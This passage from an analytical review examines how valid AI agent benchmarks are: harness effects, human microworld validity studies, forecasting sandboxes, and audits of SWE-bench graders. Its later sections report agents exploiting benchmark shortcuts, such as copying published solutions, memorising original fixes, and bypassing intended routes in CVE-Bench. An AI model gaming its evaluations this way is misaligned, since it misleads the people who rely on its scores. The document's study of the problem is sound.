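Studies disagree about whether the harness matters more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports an experiment in which a better harness raised success by 8.5 to 13.0 points with the model fixed, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0 points with the harness fixed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the range of scores due to the model was 5.2 times the range due to the harness. Both results can be right, because the harness will seem less important when the models being compared differ more in strength.

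Neither result shows whether the harness changes the ranking of models. Suppose model A scores 60 in one harness and 64 in another, while model B scores 52 and 72. Both models average 62, and scores average 12 points higher in the second harness, but A leads by eight points in the first and trails by eight in the second. Statisticians call this an interaction. Harbor's statistical model cannot detect it because it adds one effect for the model and one for the harness, with no term for particular pairings.

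*MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a way to separate the variation due to models, harnesses, their interaction and repeated runs. Its "harness share" combines the harness effect with the interaction. In the invented example, that share would be 100 per cent if runs did not vary, even though the models differ clearly within each harness. Testers who care about rankings should report the interaction separately.

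Two papers provide direct evidence of such interactions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 66 combinations of model and harness, but it ran each task only once, so some of its reversals could be noise.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harness swaps with plain reruns to deal with this problem. On a set of hard tasks, one harness beat another by 14 points over two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the advantage did not carry over to other models. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one, so a harness may appear weak because it is badly connected.

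Changing the harness does not always produce a detectable difference in performance. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on 80 coding tasks was 1.25 percentage points lower in its developer's own harness than in a neutral one. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible.

### Changing time, computing limits and rules

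The closest parallel to the human experiments on delay is *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026). It tested computer-use agents after cutting the wait between an action and the next screenshot from the usual two or three seconds to 28 milliseconds or less.

The environment's time per task fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, but GPT-6 Astra's total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. The agent often received a screenshot before the program had responded to its last action. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, it received a screenshot without the window and had to ask for another. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that models have not been trained to work at different speeds, in which case a shorter delay can be harmful simply because it is unfamiliar.

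They also varied how much reasoning a model could do. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 57.6 per cent instead of 33.6 and finished sooner, because it stopped repeating actions that didn't work. The amount of reasoning also changed which harness was better for GPT-5.6 Luna. At low effort, the model scored 75.6 per cent with the Codex harness and 61.8 per cent with a direct connection. At medium effort, it scored 67.6 per cent with Codex and 75.6 per cent with the direct connection. These scores come from 50 tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

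In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most models recovered from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses, and their scores on τ-bench stayed close to those without faults. The effects of rewording the instructions varied widely between model families, so rewording is more likely than these faults to change rankings. The tested faults covered only a small part of the problems agents meet in real use, which include changes to the format of a database. *StressWeb* (2026) disturbed the websites that agents use and found that models did not always rank in the same order as on undisturbed sites.

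*AdaExploreBench* (2026) comes closer to a microworld, since its environments have hidden rules that change during the test. Agents had trouble exploring these rules and noticing when they changed. But the paper leaves systematically varying the size of the changes to future work, so it doesn't show how scores depend on that size.

The prediction that altered dynamics change how agents rank is therefore plausible but largely untested. Changes to simulated users and harnesses clearly can change the ranking, especially when agents have similar scores or the change is large. There is much less evidence on delays, side effects and changes that happen without any action. The delay experiment used one model, and none of these studies tested several agents on the same business with both short and long delivery times and enough runs to distinguish a change in ranking from noise.

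In the Beer Game, Claude Sonnet 5.5 largely ignored goods on order while GPT-6.1 Terra counted most of them, so longer delivery delays should hurt Sonnet more. That would widen Terra's lead without changing the ranking.

### Whether agents have a single level of performance

These results support Zhu and colleagues' argument that "agent performance" is not a single quantity. Every score comes from a model with a particular harness, environment and budget, so a tester first has to decide whether to compare models or complete agents.

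Zhu and colleagues argue that models can still be compared, because controlled conditions make comparison possible. When engineers test two wings in the same wind tunnel, the results hold only for the airflow they used, but they could not compare the wings without matching the airflow. Similarly, engineers can compare racing engines on a test bench, whereas a lap time depends on the engine, the driver and the tyres together. Both measurements are useful, as long as nobody attributes a fast lap to the engine alone.

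Critics worry that a standard harness would discourage better designs. Zhu and colleagues propose ranking models and complete agents separately to avoid this. They also warn against using a commercial product as the standard harness, because its developer may have tuned it for one model. Other models' scores would then depend partly on how well they work with that harness.

But they concede that no standard harness is neutral, which limits their reply. A shared harness makes a comparison fair in that harness, but the winner may lose in the one a company actually uses. How much this matters depends on the size of the interaction between model and harness. A test with only one harness cannot measure that, but a leaderboard could by running a few of its models in several harnesses. Zhu and colleagues propose a similar check for when a benchmark changes, which is to run some of the same agents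 on the old and new versions and link the two sets of scores only if the agents rank in the same order.

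## Studies that predict success outside the simulation

An employer who gives applicants the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt business, wants to know who will do well at work. Agreement between two simulations, or a ranking that persists when the harness changes, is only indirect evidence that a test can predict this. Direct evidence of criterion validity requires outcomes from outside the test. Psychologists have compared microworld scores with job ratings, pay and school grades. AI researchers have begun to compare sandbox scores with how well the same models forecast real events.

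### Scores, supervisors and salaries

Danner and colleagues had supervisors rate the employees in their study on five statements, such as whether the person achieves the objectives set for them. The number of months in which an employee made a gain in the Tailorshop correlated at 0.19 with these ratings. If supervisors rated all 158 employees, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.34. The correlation with income was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

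The other score for the same games, the total change in the company's value, had correlations of 0.15 with the ratings and 0.01 with income. Neither was significant, so only one of the four correlations was significant. If all four true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would still occur about one time in ten.

Holding reasoning constant raised the Tailorshop's correlation with the ratings slightly, from 0.19 to 0.22. The intelligence test had almost no correlation with the ratings in this sample (−0.03), so controlling for it could hardly lower the Tailorshop's correlation. Intelligence tests usually predict job performance fairly well, so these employees, or these ratings, provide a weak test of whether the Tailorshop predicts anything that an intelligence test doesn't.

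Funke and colleagues cite a second Tailorshop study, by Kersting, and results for tests made of small systems. All of these figures hold reasoning constant:

| Test | Outcome | Link with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tailorshop (Danner and colleagues) | Supervisors' ratings | 0.22 |
| Tailorshop (Danner and colleagues) | Income | 0.05, not significant |
| Tailorshop (Kersting) | Ratings of job performance | 0.29 |
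| MicroDYN and MicroFIN | Income | 0.14 |
| MicroDYN and MicroFIN | Days of training per year | 0.14 |
| MicroDYN and MicroFIN | Complexity of the job | Not significant |

Funke and colleagues conclude that the Tailorshop is slightly better at predicting professional success, and the small systems at predicting science grades. The Tailorshop's advantage depends on which outcome is chosen. Income is the only outcome in the table that researchers compared with both kinds of test, and the small systems predicted it better. However, the samples differ, and a gap between 0.05 and 0.14 could easily be chance.

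The link between MicroDYN and school grades is also less certain than it first appeared. In many studies it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for reasoning, especially when they measured intelligence broadly. A single matrix test covers only part of intelligence, so some of what MicroDYN seems to add to the prediction of grades may come from parts of intelligence the matrix test missed.

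### Choosing between two candidates

Suppose that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and that an employer takes the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants. The chance that this person is also the better worker is

*1/2 + arcsin(r)/π*

where *r* is the correlation between scores and performance, and the arcsine is in radians. The employer can be more confident if the scores are far apart. The last column below assumes that one applicant scored one standard deviation above the average and the other one standard deviation below it:

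| Correlation | Two random applicants | Two applicants far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 86% |

A test with a correlation of 0.2 is therefore not much better than a coin flip for a single choice, but it can still be useful to an employer who makes many. Workers hired from the top-scoring tenth of a large pool would be, on average, 0.35 standard deviations better than randomly chosen ones. A company that picks one AI model to run its customer service doesn't get this benefit, because it makes only one choice.

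The true correlations may be higher than the observed ones. Researchers usually study people who already have the job, and if the employer selected them partly for the ability in question, their scores vary less than applicants' scores do. When the spread shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation of *r* becomes

*r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)*

With *r* at 0.40 and *u* at 0.6, this is 0.25. Noise in the ratings lowers it further. The five statements in Danner and colleagues' questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.91, but that shows only that each supervisor answered similar questions similarly, and another supervisor might have rated the same person differently. If two supervisors' ratings of the same person would correlate at 0.5, the 0.25 falls to 0.25 × √0.5, or 0.18. A respectable correlation of 0.40 among applicants would then be reduced to about the Heidelberg result.

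*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* tested doctors on simulated trauma cases. Their diagnostic performance in the simulation correlated with their performance at work only if they had high caseloads. Here too, noise in the outcome may be the explanation, because chance strongly affects the short record of a doctor who sees few such patients. But the doctors' willingness to transfer simulated patients did not correlate with what they did at work, and the study concludes that the simulation can't yet replace workplace assessment.

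Corrections for noise and restricted range should not be used to explain away every low figure. The employees in Danner and colleagues' study ranged from service workers to senior officials, so the range of their scores may not have been restricted much. Nobody knows how well a second supervisor would have agreed with the first.

### Management simulations and business games

Researchers have reported much higher figures for the Strategic Management Simulation, which the psychologist Siegfried Streufert helped to develop. Participants read messages about an unfolding situation and choose their responses from a menu. Everyone gets the same information at the same simulated times but can act whenever they like. The program scores nine aspects of their decisions, such as initiative, use of information and the number of strategic actions.

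*Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?* (Satish, Mendell and colleagues, 2012) reports a correlation above 0.60 between test scores and real-life success, as measured by income, job level, promotions and the judgement of peers. The test has four parallel scenarios, so researchers can retest people with a different problem, and the retest correlations were 0.72 to 0.94. The paper cites two sources for these figures, a 1988 paper by Streufert, Pogash and Piasecki and a later analysis of the German version.

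A correlation of 0.60 would be remarkable, since in summaries of hiring research an intelligence test combined with a structured interview reaches about 0.63. But the result calls for caution. Streufert co-wrote the 2012 paper, and his consulting firm sells the test. With nine scores and several criteria, there are also many correlations to choose from. Combining the scores can inflate the correlation further. If researchers choose the weights that best fit 50 managers, even nine useless scores will typically produce a correlation with success of about √(9/49), or 0.43, in those same managers. Researchers would need to test the weights on a new sample to detect this.

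It also matters when the researchers record success. If they compare test scores with managers' current ranks, they can't tell whether good decision-makers get promoted or whether senior managers have had more practice at the kind of decision the test contains. A sample that ranges from trainees to executives would make the correlation even larger.

The 2012 experiment raises a question about how stable the scores are. Satish and colleagues tested 22 people, mostly students, in an office-like room with different amounts of carbon dioxide in the air. When the concentration rose from 600 to 2,500 parts per million, the average score for basic strategy fell from 27.2 to 1.7 and the average for initiative fell from 20.1 to 1.4. The researchers write that some effects are so large as "to almost defy credibility". If the effects are real, scores from applicants who take the test in different rooms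 may not be comparable. The harmful effect of alcohol on scores, which Satish and colleagues count as further evidence of validity, would appear on almost any demanding test.

In *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games*, Wolfe and Roberts (1992) followed the careers of 142 American business students for five years after they had run simulated companies in teams of four or five. At the end of the game, the students ranked their teammates on seven qualities, including leadership and influence on decisions. Each student's average ranking correlated at 0.32 with the number of promotions and 0.22 with income, but not with job satisfaction. Aptitude scores did not predict any of these outcomes.

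All the students had just graduated, so differences in age and seniority can't explain much of this. But the predictor was the opinion of people who had worked with a student, not the simulated company's performance. The results for company performance are weaker. In *External Validation*, Norris and Snyder (1981) found no significant link between success in a business game and three measures of career success. They also found none in a later study, but it used team results, so a good player on a bad team would have counted as a bad player. Wolfe and Roberts's earlier study had each student run a company alone. Profits and returns predicted salaries and promotions, but only weakly, and grades and aptitude scores were more closely related to salary.

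The human studies suggest that a single simulation predicts success at work with a correlation of perhaps 0.2 to 0.3, and that the correlation depends as much on which outcome is measured as on which simulation is used. If agents are similar, a sandbox score should predict real results only modestly after controlling for models' general ability.

### Forecasting in a simulated civilization and in the real world

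The first results for AI models look far better than that. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, tested language models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade, form alliances and fight. The models do not play. They read reports from three points in a game and answer three kinds of question:

- Some concern the future, such as how much money a civilization will have or whether it will capture a city.
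- Others concern hidden facts, such as which civilization has the most aggressive personality.
- The rest concern interventions, such as what will change if someone destroys several cities. The researchers know the answer because they can replay a saved game with and without the change.

The test is therefore more like answering the questionnaire in the sugar factory experiments than running the factory. Li and colleagues combine the answers into an index on which simple baselines score 0 and 100 is an estimated ceiling. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 11 models in the main comparison, with 29.5.

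Li and colleagues compared this index with leaderboards on which models forecast real events. ForecastBench has two overlapping leaderboards, and the others come from the forecasting site Metaculus and from Prophet Arena. The last column shows how far the correlation moves when one model is left out:

| Leaderboard | Models | Correlation | Leaving out one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench Tournament | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.46 to 1.00 |
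| ForecastBench Preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.91 |

To test whether chance could explain these correlations, the researchers shuffled the scores among the models and counted how often the correlation was at least as strong. The Tournament panel had four models, whose scores can be arranged in only 24 ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value was therefore 2/24, or 0.083, so no correlation in that panel could have been significant. The correlations in the two five-model panels were significant, and the one in Prophet Arena narrowly missed significance. Pooling all four panels gave a correlation of 0.73, and chance would produce one at least that strong about once in a hundred times.

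Some of the researchers' choices may have favored this result. They fixed the index's weights in advance, but they refined the rules for which leaderboard entries counted after looking at existing results. Their calculations also leave out the uncertainty in the leaderboard scores. Even so, it is fairly clear that models with a high index tend to forecast real events better.

### How general progress produces a correlation

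Correlations like these can appear across a mixed group of models even if the two tests require no specific skill in common, because larger models do better on most things, as Kearns pointed out, and so do newer ones.

Suppose that two tests each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. General ability accounts for 0.81 of the variance in each test, and other things account for 0.19. Now take only models of the same generation, whose general ability spreads a third as widely. The general part of the variance shrinks to 0.81/9, or 0.09, and the correlation becomes

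*0.09 / (0.09 + 0.19) = 0.32.*

A study across all available models will report the first figure, but a buyer choosing between this month's three best models needs the second.

Li and colleagues argue that their index measures something specific to forecasting, because it correlates more strongly with the leaderboards than with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability (0.76 across 11 models). This is the wrong comparison. What matters is whether the game predicts real forecasting better than the general index does, and the paper's appendix contains the figures, for models that have all three scores:

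| Leaderboard | Models | Correlation with the game index | Correlation with the general index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench Tournament | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench Preliminary | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

On three of the four leaderboards, the general index predicted real forecasting slightly better. The exception is based on data from three models.

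The Tournament panel's result depends heavily on one weak model. Its lowest correlation, 0.46, comes from leaving out Gemma 4 31B, which scores far below the other three models on both the game index and the general index. The Preliminary panel depends less on Gemma, since the correlation among the other four models, all strong, is 0.92. However, those four are within 1.1 points of one another on the leaderboard, so small errors in their scores could change their order.

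A partial correlation addresses the question directly. For the five models on FutureEval, the game index and the general index correlate at 0.948, so the partial correlation between the game and real forecasting is

*(0.954 − 0.948 × 0.987) / √((1 − 0.948²) × (1 − 0.987²)) = 0.36.*

With five models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.98, which covers almost every possible value. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the four models on ForecastBench Preliminary, but with so few models, chance would produce a figure that large about three times in ten. The data are compatible with the game adding anything from nothing to a great deal to the general index.

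Li and colleagues also point out that scores on the questions about hidden facts hardly correlate with the general index, so the game does seem to measure something besides general ability. But that is not yet a reason to think that whatever else it measures helps with real forecasts. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on FutureEval, although Sol was the best of the 11 models at the hidden-facts questions in the basic setting and Kimi barely beat chance.

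The hidden-facts questions may be more useful for predicting how well a model can guide decisions. Li and colleagues had four models advise an agent that was playing the game. Kimi was the best of the four at questions about the future, but its advice made the agent's plans slightly worse on average. Advice from Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved them. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, and these results still come from inside the game.

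### Designs that could separate the two

Testing more models would help most. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, researchers need about 30 models with all three scores. For a partial correlation of 0.3, they need about 86. Both figures assume that the models are independent, which related models are not. Researchers could also add a second sandbox unrelated to forecasting, such as a simulated shop. If the shop predicted the forecasting leaderboards as well as the simulated civilizations did, there would be no reason to think the civilizations measure forecasting better than the shop does.

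Experiments avoid the problem of general progress. A developer could train a model on forecasts in the game and check whether it then forecasts real events better than the original model, while its general index stays the same. The two versions would otherwise be identical, so neither age nor size could explain the improvement.

Robotics is well suited to this approach because researchers can give a robot the same task in simulation and on a real table. However, physical trials are harder to run in large numbers. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that a program can reset a simulated environment and run many copies at once, whereas resetting a real one takes physical action.

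Few physical trials mean noisy results. Suppose that researchers compare several control programs whose true success rates lie around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and give each program 20 physical trials. Chance adds a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 points, so the reliability of the physical results is

*10² / (10² + 11.2²) = 0.44.*

Even a perfect simulator would correlate with these results at only √0.44, or about 0.67. Including a few programs that hardly worked would raise the correlation sharply, but for the same reason that including Gemma 4 31B raised it on the Tournament leaderboard.

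A more informative test is to make the same change in the simulation and the laboratory. Researchers could make both tables more slippery and see whether one program's success rate falls by a similar amount. If it fell from 70 to 50 per cent in simulation and from 60 to 42 per cent on the real table, the simulator would have predicted the effect well, despite being too easy overall. If it fell only in simulation, researchers would have reason to doubt how the simulator models friction, even if its scores correlated at 0.9 with physical results across programs.

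## Expert review and audits of what sandbox graders accept

A comparison between simulated and real results is only as accurate as the scores it uses. If a grader passes work that an expert would send back, the score overstates an agent's success even on the sandbox tasks. Software is a good field for checking this because many coding tasks come from real projects whose maintainers can inspect the agent's code.

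### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a fault report and the accepted pull request (a developer's proposed change to the code) that fixed the fault. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's grading. Each task has two sets of tests, and the agent has to pass every test in both without seeing them. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else.

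In one task, a function should find every number *x* for which *xⁿ* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. With *n* = 5, *a* = 289 and *p* = 17, 0 is a solution because 17 divides 289 exactly, but the function left it out. A test can run the function on these numbers and check that the answers include 0, but it can't check whether the new code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

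Tests also miss some faults in what the code does. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had successfully changed. The official tests caught 77.1 per cent of them. These bugs were artificial, so the figure doesn't measure how many real changes contain an unnoticed fault.

### What maintainers thought of passing changes

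The most direct check is a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. These covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR included the 31 that failed to see whether good work had failed the tests.

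METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. This precaution matters because the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found reviewers less willing to accept AI-written revisions than human ones, even when both had passed automated checks. For revisions that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version and 21 were more willing.

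The maintainers reviewed the changes as they normally would, but without the projects' automatic checks. Two of METR's decisions favoured the agents. It asked the maintainers not to mind if a change came without its own tests, and it removed leftover debugging files before the review.

As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent.

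After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to recover the approximate averages behind them. If *M* is the unadjusted merge rate, then

*M/0.68 − M = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7,*

so *M* is about 23 per cent and the average test score about 58 per cent. The maintainers would thus have merged roughly 40 per cent of the passing changes, or a little under 60 per cent after the adjustment. METR's summary, that they would not merge roughly half, lies between the two.

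The adjustment is uncertain because the 68 per cent baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's margins of error don't include. A true baseline of 55 per cent would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81 per cent would widen it to about 30. The conclusion that the tests are too lenient holds across this range.

Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the fault at all. According to The Decoder, many rejections were due to basic functional errors. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainer review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often (61 and 63 of the reviewed changes), METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic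 models.

METR's study suggests that someone who reads a 60 per cent score as "resolves 60 per cent of real issues" will expect too much from an agent that works without feedback. METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better prompts might also solve many of the quality problems.

METR also reports that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much weaker. The difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release, and it reverses for scikit-learn.

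### Newer models and stricter graders

All five models are at least a year old. Goel and colleagues examined code changes by 18 newer models, which solved between 64.0 and 89.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. They studied only one common complaint, that agents change more than they need to. They undid each block of a change separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

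The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. On average, 88.7 per cent of the code blocks in an agent's change were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4 per cent in a developer's, so by this measure agents pad their code no more than people do.

However, the tests again determine which code counts as needed, and they miss some code that serves a purpose. When Goel and colleagues added further checks of how the code behaved, the agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. They also found almost no correlation (−0.10) between a model's score on SWE-bench Verified and how much of its code was needed, so a buyer can't assume that the highest-scoring model writes the least unnecessary code.

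A grader can also include the maintainers' own standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and made some of them blockers. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Programs check some criteria and a language model judges others.

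In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the new function sends its output, only the first line of that warning would go to the new destination.

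Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, averaging 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. Stronger models have come out since, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the leaderboard has moved to version 2.0. The scores can't be compared with METR's merge rates, because the tasks are harder and the score includes partial credit for style. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells its own coding agent.

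The number of AI-written changes that real projects merge is a poor substitute for expert review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) shows why. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who opened the request also merged it in 95 per cent of cases, and in 90 per cent nobody else had approved it. The median request waited less than half an hour. Merge rates like these mostly reflect developers accepting their own work.

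### Tests that fail correct work

METR started from changes that had passed, so it mainly found tests that were too lenient. OpenAI started from failures and found tests that were too strict. It examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 27.6 per cent of the total, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4 per cent of the tasks, they found serious faults that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

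In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the task description. One set of tests imports a function by a name that the description doesn't include, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. In the missing-zero task, for example, the original developer had fixed three faults at once and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

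The 59.4 per cent corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The full share of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit every task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. Three developers had already checked every task to screen out such faults.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best model in the study by Goel and colleagues scored 89.4 per cent, so it must have passed some of them. One likely reason is that the answers were in the models' training data, in which case a pass may be better evidence of recall than of skill. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. In one run, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter required by the hidden tests, which the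 model had learned from the software's later release notes.

METR's result for the same kind of error looks much more reassuring. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. But METR did not pick tasks for being unusually hard to pass, and its maintainers could reject a change for its style even if the code worked. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be as high as 19 per cent.

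OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but retracted that recommendation a few months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is faulty. Some faults cause correct work to fail, and others let incomplete work pass. The human reviewers said the main problem was tests that checked too little in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the AI-assisted review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects'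 histories.

Errors in the two directions can cancel out in the total, but they still make agents harder to tell apart. Suppose that the tests fail a fifth of acceptable changes and pass a fifth of unacceptable ones. An agent that does acceptable work on half of the tasks scores

*0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 per cent,*

which is exactly right, although a fifth of the individual verdicts are wrong. An agent that does acceptable work on 80 per cent of the tasks scores

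*0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent.*

The measured difference is 18 points, although the real difference is 30. The order of the agents is still correct because both face the same error rates. If one agent has memorised more of the original fixes, or writes worse code that still passes, the order can change too.

Developers commonly check a set of tests by confirming that it fails on the faulty program and passes with the reference fix. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that tests that pass this check can still accept wrong changes and reject correct ones. Their benchmark exposes both kinds of error by running tests on 82,579 changes that coding agents produced.

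### Valid tasks with invalid scores

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions a sandbox must meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent solved the task. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks, such as whether the agent can reach the answers.

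They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. These are some of the faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when the customer's request is impossible | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
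| KernelBench | Tests vary too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient matching of answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The agent that does nothing would have beaten one based on GPT-4o, which passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks.

The researchers also repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for traces of an attempt rather than evidence that the attack had worked. Correcting this flaw in outcome validity removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. For another type, agents succeeded so consistently that the researchers became suspicious and found that the agents could reach a server directly instead of making the application contact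 it, as intended. Blocking this route, which improved task validity, lowered success rates by 10 per cent.

The line between task validity and outcome validity is not always clear. Zhu, Jin and colleagues use the agent that does nothing as an example of poor task validity, but they also list it under checks for outcome validity. Developers can still use the distinction to find the part that needs repair.

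Microworlds also have both problems, poor scoring rules and faulty tasks. The Tailorshop's two scoring rules gave largely conflicting results for the same games, so at most one can be a good measure of how well someone runs the company. If the designer chooses a poor scoring rule, the score is a bad measure even if the game itself is sound. The modelling error that makes extra vans too valuable is a fault in the task, since a player could exploit it without managing the company well.

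### Shortcuts that exist and shortcuts that agents take

A loophole of this kind affects a score only if an agent uses it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether the sandbox offered a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Their audit covers 2,385 runs, including one for each of the 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering problems.

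Reviewers found a shortcut in 24 of the 36 AutoLab tasks. In 11 of these, the grading procedure was flawed. For example, a speed test reused the same data. In eight, the agent could see information that the sandbox should have hidden. In four, the answer was publicly known, and in one, the way the task generated its data revealed the solution.

The paper's summary reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7 per cent of AutoLab tasks. The detailed results support that figure for exposures, but they don't show that agents cheated on two-thirds of the tasks. In a task about finding an efficient sorting procedure, the agent submitted a published solution and received full marks. In two other tasks with shortcuts, a database operation and a sorting program, the agents did the work properly. In a fourth, the agent could have accessed the correct answers, but the record doesn't show that it used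 them. One AutoLab fault works against agents, because inconsistent settings can force a score of zero whatever the agent does.

Agents often used shortcuts in Frontier Science, where they are supposed to work out answers to research problems. The audit found misleading scores in 67 per cent of 494 successful runs, usually because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, and the others scored 0.403. Searching the web for a solution would be sensible in a real research job, but the benchmark is meant to measure independent reasoning.

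A language model made these judgements, so they contain some errors. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, it found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms.

Shao and colleagues argue that developers should close a shortcut even if no agent has used it yet, since a later agent may find it. This is sensible for a benchmark that will stay in use, but what the agent did matters more when interpreting an existing score. If an agent sorted the data properly, a loophole it didn't use is no reason to discount its result.

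### Tasks that nobody put in the sandbox

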